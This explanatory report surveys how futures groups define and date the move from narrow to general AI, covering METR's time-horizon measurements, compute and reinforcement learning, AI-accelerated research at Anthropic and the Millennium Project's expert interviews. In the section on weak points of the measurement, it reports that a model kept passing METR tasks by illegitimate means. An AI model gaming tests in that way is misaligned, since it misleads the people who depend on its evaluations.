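# The Transition from Narrow to General AI: How Futures Groups Assess Its Timing, Drivers and Uncertainties

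## Narrow AI, general AI and the study of possible futures

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thinking, such as recognising speech, choosing a chess move or writing a letter. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. A program that reads chest X-rays, for example, cannot plan a delivery route. Researchers call such systems narrow AI, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). The American futurist Jerome Glenn (2025) gives diagnosing illness and driving a car as examples in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, would be a single system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. It could read the X-ray, plan the route, argue a contract dispute and learn a job nobody had trained it to do. Futures researchers call the passage from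 narrow to general AI the transition, and several groups have tried to anticipate when it will come and how it might go.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't fit neatly into either category. A single model can translate, write software and explain tax law, so "narrow" describes it poorly. The Millennium Project, the futures research organisation that Glenn heads, nonetheless classed all the AI of its day as narrow in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). In the same report, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly called the generative AI of the time "a far cry from AGI".

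Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an intellect far beyond human ability, such as a system that could invent more than all the world's laboratories combined. The Millennium Project uses the term only for systems that have also become independent of people, set their own goals and keep increasing their intelligence without human control. A machine that surpassed every living scientist but did only what people asked would therefore meet the usual definition but not The Millennium Project's.

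In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, a category broad enough to include spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Agencies have since used both terms, sometimes on the same web page, so a US government document from late 2026 that mentions Super Intelligence may be about an ordinary program.

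### Four places to draw the line

There is "no universally accepted definition of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to an expert panel's terms of reference, whose English text the blog dw2 (2025) reproduces in *Governance of the transition to AGI*. The panel advised the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel's own definition appears in UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of its report.

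*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research, 2026) sets out a much more exacting definition, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts). *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the UNCPGA in May 2026, splits AGI into three stages. The table puts these beside The Millennium Project's 2023 definition.

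| Definition | What the system must do | Human yardstick | Must it rewrite itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project, 2023 | Learn, and act autonomously on novel and complex problems | As good as people or better | Yes |
| UNCPGA panel, 2025 | Most cognitive tasks | Human performance, level not given | No |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 | No |
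| Glenn, early AGI, 2026 | Diverse cognitive tasks | Human intelligence, level not given | No |
| Glenn, mid AGI, 2026 | Improve itself again and again | None | Yes |
| Glenn, later AGI, 2026 | Pass into superintelligence, beyond human control | None | Not stated |

LEAP adds two commercial conditions. The system must be on the market, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff does not count. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If an accountant's hour costs an employer $60, the system may use up to $300 of computing to produce the same work. The system must outperform nine in ten people in the job, measured at their 2025 level, so the bar does not rise as professionals get better with AI's help. The definition is still somewhat ambiguous, because a footnote to the same survey instead requires beating "the top human performance"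 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In practice, LEAP asks its forecasters when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

The UN-related panel defined AGI more loosely. Its introduction refers to most cognitive tasks and its summary to diverse ones, while The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) paraphrases this as "a broad range of tasks". These differences matter because a system can perform a wide variety of tasks and still fail at most cognitive tasks. The annex repeats the 2023 definition almost unchanged, including learning, code-editing and autonomy.

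That is less of a coincidence than it looks, because Glenn heads The Millennium Project, chaired the panel and wrote the three stages, and so was involved in three of the four definitions. The definitions also show that the meaning of AGI has changed. In 2023, The Millennium Project used AGI for a system that rewrites its own code. By May 2026, Glenn was calling such a system *mid* AGI and had added an easier stage before it. Anyone comparing a 2023 warning about AGI with a 2026 announcement that AGI has arrived should check that both refer to the same kind of system.

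Other definitions of general AI set different thresholds. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, traces one definition to 1997, when an author writing about international security described machines usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, probably uses the strictest common wording, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks.

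### One model under each definition

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a time horizon of three hours and six minutes, according to Forecasting Research. This means the model succeeded roughly four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person about that long.

That is more than enough for Glenn's early stage. The same kind of model also drafts contracts, translates and solves mathematical problems, and Glenn remarks that by this definition "some say we have achieved AGI". The panel's criterion of "most cognitive tasks" is harder to apply, because the answer depends on what counts as one task. A frontier model probably matches an ordinary person on most tasks if these are short, self-contained questions, but if they are the projects that make up jobs, such as a company audit or the design of a bridge,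 a horizon of three hours, or even of a day or two, covers only the beginning.

Mythos does not meet the 2023 definition, at least on a strict reading. The numerical parameters that such a model learns in training stay fixed afterwards. The model can take notes and adapt within a task, but it does not rebuild itself. It can write code that engineers then use to train its successor, which might count as editing its own code on a looser reading. Glenn evidently did not count it, since in the same slides he put self-rewriting systems two to five years away.

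LEAP's definition gives "not yet" for a different reason, which is breadth. A model's good score on software is little evidence of how well it would do the work of a tax adviser, insurance actuary or newspaper editor, and LEAP requires success in every such occupation. Its experts, whose median date was 2050, plainly did not think any model of spring 2026 had come close. Developers have since released stronger models, which make it easier to accept that AI has reached Glenn's early stage, but a higher score on programming does not by itself change the other two answers.

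### Why the date depends on the definition

Suppose that AI overtakes people at different kinds of work on different dates, t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. The "diverse tasks" threshold is met once AI has overtaken people at a few varied kinds of work, and the "most tasks" threshold is met at about the median date. LEAP's threshold is met only after the last date, max(t₁, …, tₙ), once the price has also come down. If AI overtook professionals in software in 2026, in law in 2030 and in psychotherapy in 2045, one observer could date general AI to 2030 and another to 2045 while agreeing on all the facts. The more unevenly AI improves, the wider this gap becomes. Self-rewriting has no fixed place among these dates. It could come before or after the median date, and if it came early it might bring all the other dates forward.

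Published dates differ in this way. Everyone on the UN-related panel thought that AGI might well arrive within this decade. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which defines AGI as a system that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work, considers arrival between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, plausible. LEAP's date is 2050. The groups disagree partly because they consulted different people, but LEAP's date is also a median, the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. That is a stronger claim than "might well" or "plausible". LEAP's median expert also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century, which is compatible with RAND Europe's range.

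Whether the transition is an event or a gradual change also depends partly on the definition of general AI. Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023, starting with "Emerging". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) assesses which human mental abilities an AI system has, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of those abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Under definitions like these, AI becomes general by degrees, and any single date for the transition depends on where someone chooses to set the threshold.

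The main argument for a sudden jump is that an AI system that can improve itself may thereby get better at improving itself. Ben Goertzel, the head of the AI network SingularityNET, told The Millennium Project in 2023 that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI fairly soon. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and new chips and long experiments take time however capable the designer is. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the same collection that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one, which assumes that developers have some choice between them. Even gradual progress can have abrupt effects. For example, an AI system that gets steadily cheaper changes little in an office until it costs less than the staff.

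### What futures research does

Futures research, also known as foresight, is the structured study of what may happen and what people could do about it. Its practitioners usually distinguish four kinds of future. A possible future is anything that could happen, however unlikely, such as every government banning large AI models next year. A plausible future is one that could believably develop from the present. A probable future is one that somebody judges likely. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, even if it is improbable. Many people, for example, would like a worldwide agreement on safe AI but do not expect one. Much confusion about AI comes from mistaking one kind of future for another, as when a writer describes a plausible disaster and readers take it for a prediction.

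A forecast is a claim about what is probable, and the best forecasts specify an outcome, a date and a probability. LEAP's median expert, for instance, gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Anyone can check such a claim when the date comes. A single forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but over many forecasts, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

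A scenario is a coherent story of one plausible future, and it is normally not assigned a probability. Planners use scenarios to test whether a plan would work in that future. Detail makes a scenario more useful for this but also less likely to come true. A story with five independent steps, each 70% likely, has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, although each added step may make it feel more convincing. Failing to come true is therefore a minor fault in a scenario. It is more serious if the steps do not follow from one another, or if all the scenarios in a set share an unexamined assumption.

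No one has observed a transition to general AI, so forecasters have no record from which to extrapolate with confidence and must rely on judgement. Asking a group helps because averaging many judgements removes some of the individual error, though less when people err in the same direction. If σ is the typical size of one person's error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of n answers has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.3, twenty people bring the error down to 58% of one person's, and 335 people only to 55%. Beyond a modest number, a group therefore gains far more from adding different kinds of people than from adding similar ones. People who study AGI for a living risk sharing the same errors, since they tend to read the same papers and may have entered the field because they expected AGI soon.

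Policy questions call for wide consultation for another reason, unrelated to accuracy. Diplomats know which treaties governments will sign, and a programmer in Nairobi may see harms that one in San Francisco misses. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it. This argument concerns consent as much as knowledge, so a wide consultation can be useful for policy even if it tells us little about when AGI will arrive.

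### The Millennium Project

The Millennium Project began in 1996 and is based in Washington. It works through more than 70 "nodes", mostly national groups of people and institutions that find local experts and put its questions to them. More than 4,500 experts have taken part in its research, according to The Millennium Project (2026). Its best-known publications are the *State of the Future* reports, which survey global trends and problems. It also publishes a handbook of futures methods. It campaigns on AI as well as researching it. Its press release presents the AGI study as a way to prevent "the Greatest Threat in Human History", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped pay for the first phase. Its campaigning need not distort the experts' answers, but it helps explain why most of the questions concern control and governance and few concern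 dates.

In the first phase, published in 2023, the project gathered the views of 55 AI leaders and thinkers on 22 questions. In the second, 335 people from 65 countries assessed about 40 possible rules for AGI and five models of global governance through a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers until the survey closes. In the third, five authors each wrote a scenario of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035. The complete study appeared in August 2026.

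## Measurements of how general AI systems have become, and what drives the change

Researchers can't measure generality directly, so they measure how well an AI system does one kind of work and then check whether it does as well at others. The most widely shared series of these measurements comes from METR and mainly covers software.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A test score of 60% is a poor guide to what a system could do in a job. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

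METR starts by hiring people with about five years' experience, on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then gives a model software for running commands and editing files, sets it to work six times on each task and checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

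P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, a rises with the model's ability, and b describes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 0.5, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 0.8. The two can be far apart. For example, if a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, they fall from four to one (80%) to even (50%) over two doublings. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of three hours.

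The horizon measures task difficulty, but people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. When AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps) complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the one for o1 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI. The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026).

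| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold, from 4 minutes to 12 hours, which is about 7.5 doublings. The two releases were 35 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. METR, which fits a line through all the leading models rather than just two, got doubling times of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and about seven months for the whole period since 2019. Within the table, the doubling time fell from more than six months between GPT-4 and o1 to less than three and a half months between o1 and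 Claude Opus 4.6.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for this update, so the working week is not strictly comparable with the 12 hours in the table. When METR last changed its tasks, in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

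### Weak points of the measurement

The January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the human time for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and why METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

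Cheating can affect time-horizon estimates even more than the shortage of long tasks. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept finding illegitimate ways to pass, according to Metavert. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

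The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the slope of the series is more reliable than any single value. The slope could still change if METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

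Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Part of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 therefore required less improvement than it seems to. This does not explain the faster growth since o1, because all of that growth is above 30 minutes.

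The largest doubt is how well the tasks represent real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The contractors also start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task resembles two hours' work for a new employee, and someone who knew the project might need far less time. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of letting a program score it. The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average, and success varies widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

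### Ability in other domains

ARC-AGI-3, a test very different from office programming, consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in March 2026 people could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference came from the software around the model, so a benchmark score measures the whole system and not just the model.

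AI has advanced at least as fast in mathematics. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that on 18 October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later.

AI systems succeed less fully when their work needs another professional's approval. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to test whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's changes to it. A maintainer may reject a change that passes every automatic test, perhaps because it is hard to read or solves the wrong problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's own comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*,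 2026).

Progress is slowest where the work consists mostly of judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review report. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks were hard for the same models that finish a week's programming, though they are only two kinds of task and come from a field that METR's staff know unusually well.

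Researchers call such a profile "jagged", meaning far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others that people find no harder. Performance is also uneven within single occupations. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running finished models), so an average over all these tasks would describe none of them well.

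METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. How much that matters for the transition depends on whether the weaker domains improve as quickly as software does. If a domain's horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's but also doubles every four months, it trails software by 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. However, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research work lags much further behind. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times longer than those on Google's. At OpenAI, the gap widened between June and October. Naam converted the benchmark figures from another index,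 which makes the exact ratios doubtful, but even a fairly large error would not eliminate a gap of that size.

### Computing power, money and electricity

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it predicts its training text better. With more computing power, they can use more parameters and more text, and prediction errors fall fairly regularly as both increase. More computing power also lets a finished model reason for longer about a hard question and lets researchers try more ideas.

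Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). Spending cannot grow by 80% a year for long unless customers eventually pay for it. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, yet the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If investors lost patience, this spending would weaken as a driver within a year or two, regardless of scientific progress.

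AI chips need electricity to run, though electricity does not itself make a model more capable. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). That is a rise of about 16% a year, far slower than the growth in spending. More efficient chips can account for part of that gap. The agency also points to slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, which more spending cannot quickly fix.

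### Algorithms, data and reinforcement learning

A training method that reaches a given level of ability with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Researchers account for this with effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains in efficiency. These gains tend to get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Some may work only in very large models, in which case progress in algorithms would slow if the hardware stopped growing.

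The supply of data also limits progress. A language model learns facts, styles and patterns of reasoning from examples, and public text written by people accumulates much more slowly than computing power. Developers supplement it with model-written text, recordings of experts at work and artificial environments where agents can practise. These additions help most where someone can separate good examples from bad ones. Some of what experts know may never have been written down, such as an accountant's reasons for distrusting a client's figures.

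Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers used this at scale to create "reasoning models" such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models.

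The method depends on having a way to check results. A computer can verify a proof or run a program within seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree then. This difference explains much of the unevenness in the test results. The reliance on checks also helps explain the cheating, since training rewards any way of passing them.

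### AI as a researcher

AI can also speed up the search for better algorithms and data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

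It is surprisingly hard to find out how much time this saves. METR has tried to compare developers working with and without AI, but many now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without it, METR (2026) reported in February. The people who refuse are probably those who gain most, so the experiment would understate the benefit. Asking people is easier but has the opposite weakness. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents put the rise in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times and the rise in their speed at three times. Earlier research by METR had found that programmers greatly overestimate such gains, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

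Counting output also has problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) concluded that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

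### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took a different approach and examined whether the models themselves were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

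METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

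Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. "Twice as fast" here means gaining twice as many index points per year, but an index point has no natural size. If points at the top of the scale are easier to gain than those at the bottom, the true speed-up is smaller.

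METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone and use this to forecast when AI will automate research.

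Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion, however. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

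The acceleration could also have happened without AI's help. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about why the faster pace has lasted. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted parts. Further measurements should help distinguish the two explanations, because after a one-time gain the index would keep rising at its new, steady rate, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up its own development should make it rise faster and faster.

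*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if METR is right, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Suppose hardware and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If hardware still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must triple. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for uncertainty about the earlier steps, Cotra estimates a factor of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because such self-reports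 have been unreliable and the calculation depends heavily on an assumed formula.

The need for experiments may also eventually slow the process. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest version of this claim, since research has already sped up that much without reaching the limit. The limit could still apply later. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

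## Interviews with AI leaders about the route to general AI

METR's measurements show how fast AI systems have improved, but not what they still lack. In the first phase of its study, The Millennium Project collected views on those gaps from people who build AI or write about it, and published them in August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Some developers thought AGI possible within ten years. According to The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), it would probably also take ten years to negotiate international agreements, design a governance system and begin to put it into practice, so the project started early.

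### How the project collected its answers

A steering committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, wrote 22 questions and chose 55 people from the US, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia to answer them. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for the work. The questions covered AGI's origin, values, governance and control, and participants chose which ones to answer. Answers from 31 of the 55 appear under Question 1, about "the possible trajectory ahead" from narrow AI to AGI.

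Some participants gave interviews and some wrote replies. For the others, The Millennium Project used public statements. Sam Altman's views, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog, and those of Microsoft's Eric Horvitz came from a scientific paper about GPT-4. People quoted from public statements may never have seen the questions or the project's definition of AGI. One reply, to a question about arms races, came from ChatGPT.

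This mixture does little harm if the aim is to collect arguments, since a good reason for expecting one route is just as good in a lecture as in an interview. But it does not support a tally of opinion, because the number of people who favour a route depends on whom the committee chose and which statements it selected, and nobody asked the participants for probabilities. Two summaries of the same answers show how easily impressions of the majority can differ. *Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023) gives "AGI development itself should not be regulated" as the message of many respondents, while the press release *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (Millennium Project, 2023) calls for a UN convention and an agency to enforce it.

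Participants also had ties to one another and to the project. Nine worked at OpenAI or Google. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn belonged to the Future of Life Institute, one of the two funders. Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, was both a participant and a member of the project's AGI team, which also included an editor from Ben Goertzel's SingularityNET. Dan Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, had first interviewed Jerome Glenn in 2020. Agreement among the participants is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be, though these ties do not make their arguments worse.

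In the discussion that Heinonen and Pättikangas recorded, Finnish futures researchers noted that the interviewees were overwhelmingly men, mostly from the US or China, and wondered whether people from the Global South would have answered differently. No one on the list of interviewees had an affiliation in Africa, India or Latin America. For the second phase, the project recruited "a much broader international panel" that included diplomats, lawyers and ethicists (The Millennium Project, 2024).

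### Larger models and learning from rewards

Several participants thought that the methods behind GPT-4 would lead most or all of the way to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) could be enough to surpass human intelligence. The prediction error that training reduces is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Memorising common phrases reduces L at first. To reduce it further, the model has to capture whatever produced the text. Someone predicting the last line of a long calculation, for instance, does far better by working it out than by remembering similar ones.

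The obvious objection is that a perfect predictor would also reproduce the mistakes of the people who wrote the text. Sutskever expected "something small" in addition to next-token prediction, perhaps self-play, in which AI agents learn by competing or cooperating. The press release replaced his phrase "next token prediction" with "the next advance", which turned a claim about a training method into a warning that the very next step might overtake people.

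Gabriel Mukobi, then a doctoral student at Stanford, also saw only a small gap between language models and AGI. He expected GPT-4, 5, 6 and their successors to carry out longer tasks and recover better from failure. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences compared the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain with the one trillion parameters in the largest language models, and expected human-level ability to emerge at some point as models grew. Fewer than seven doublings would close that hundredfold gap, but brain connections and parameters are different things, and no one knows how many parameters would be equivalent to one connection.

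Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put more weight on reinforcement learning. He cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games without access to their rules. MuZero learns to predict the reward of a move, the likely final result and which moves are worth considering, and it uses these predictions to search ahead. Legg saw the next step as a system that could work out what in the physical world matters for reaching a goal. He expected other kinds of learning to help.

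The Russian participant saw another advantage of reinforcement learning in a system's ability to keep updating itself as it acts. But the participant also pointed out that such a system has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they work, which is acceptable in a game of Go but not in a self-driving car or a hospital.

### World models and new architectures

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to abandon both methods. He proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns from observation but does not try to predict every detail. Suppose x is the first half of a video and y the second half. An encoder E turns each half into a compact description, and a predictor P learns to make

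‖P(E(x), z) − E(y)‖²

as small as possible, where z stands for what x leaves open, such as whether a car will turn left or right. The system can then ignore the movement of every leaf in the background and concentrate on the car. There is a catch, since an encoder that gives every video the same description makes prediction perfect and useless, so the training has to prevent this. With several such predictors working at different time scales, LeCun argued, a machine could plan.

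Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought planning over long periods was one of the main abilities AI lacked. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could look 50 or 60 moves ahead. If a robot sends its motors a command every millisecond, looking that many commands ahead covers about a twentieth of a second, while a ten-minute walk takes 600,000 commands. People manage because they plan at several levels at once, from "go to the shop" down to a single step, and they learn many of these levels from their culture. Russell also thought that language models lacked a coherent internal model of the world. He expected researchers to find training constraints that produce one, and to combine neural networks with symbolic and probabilistic methods that need fewer examples.

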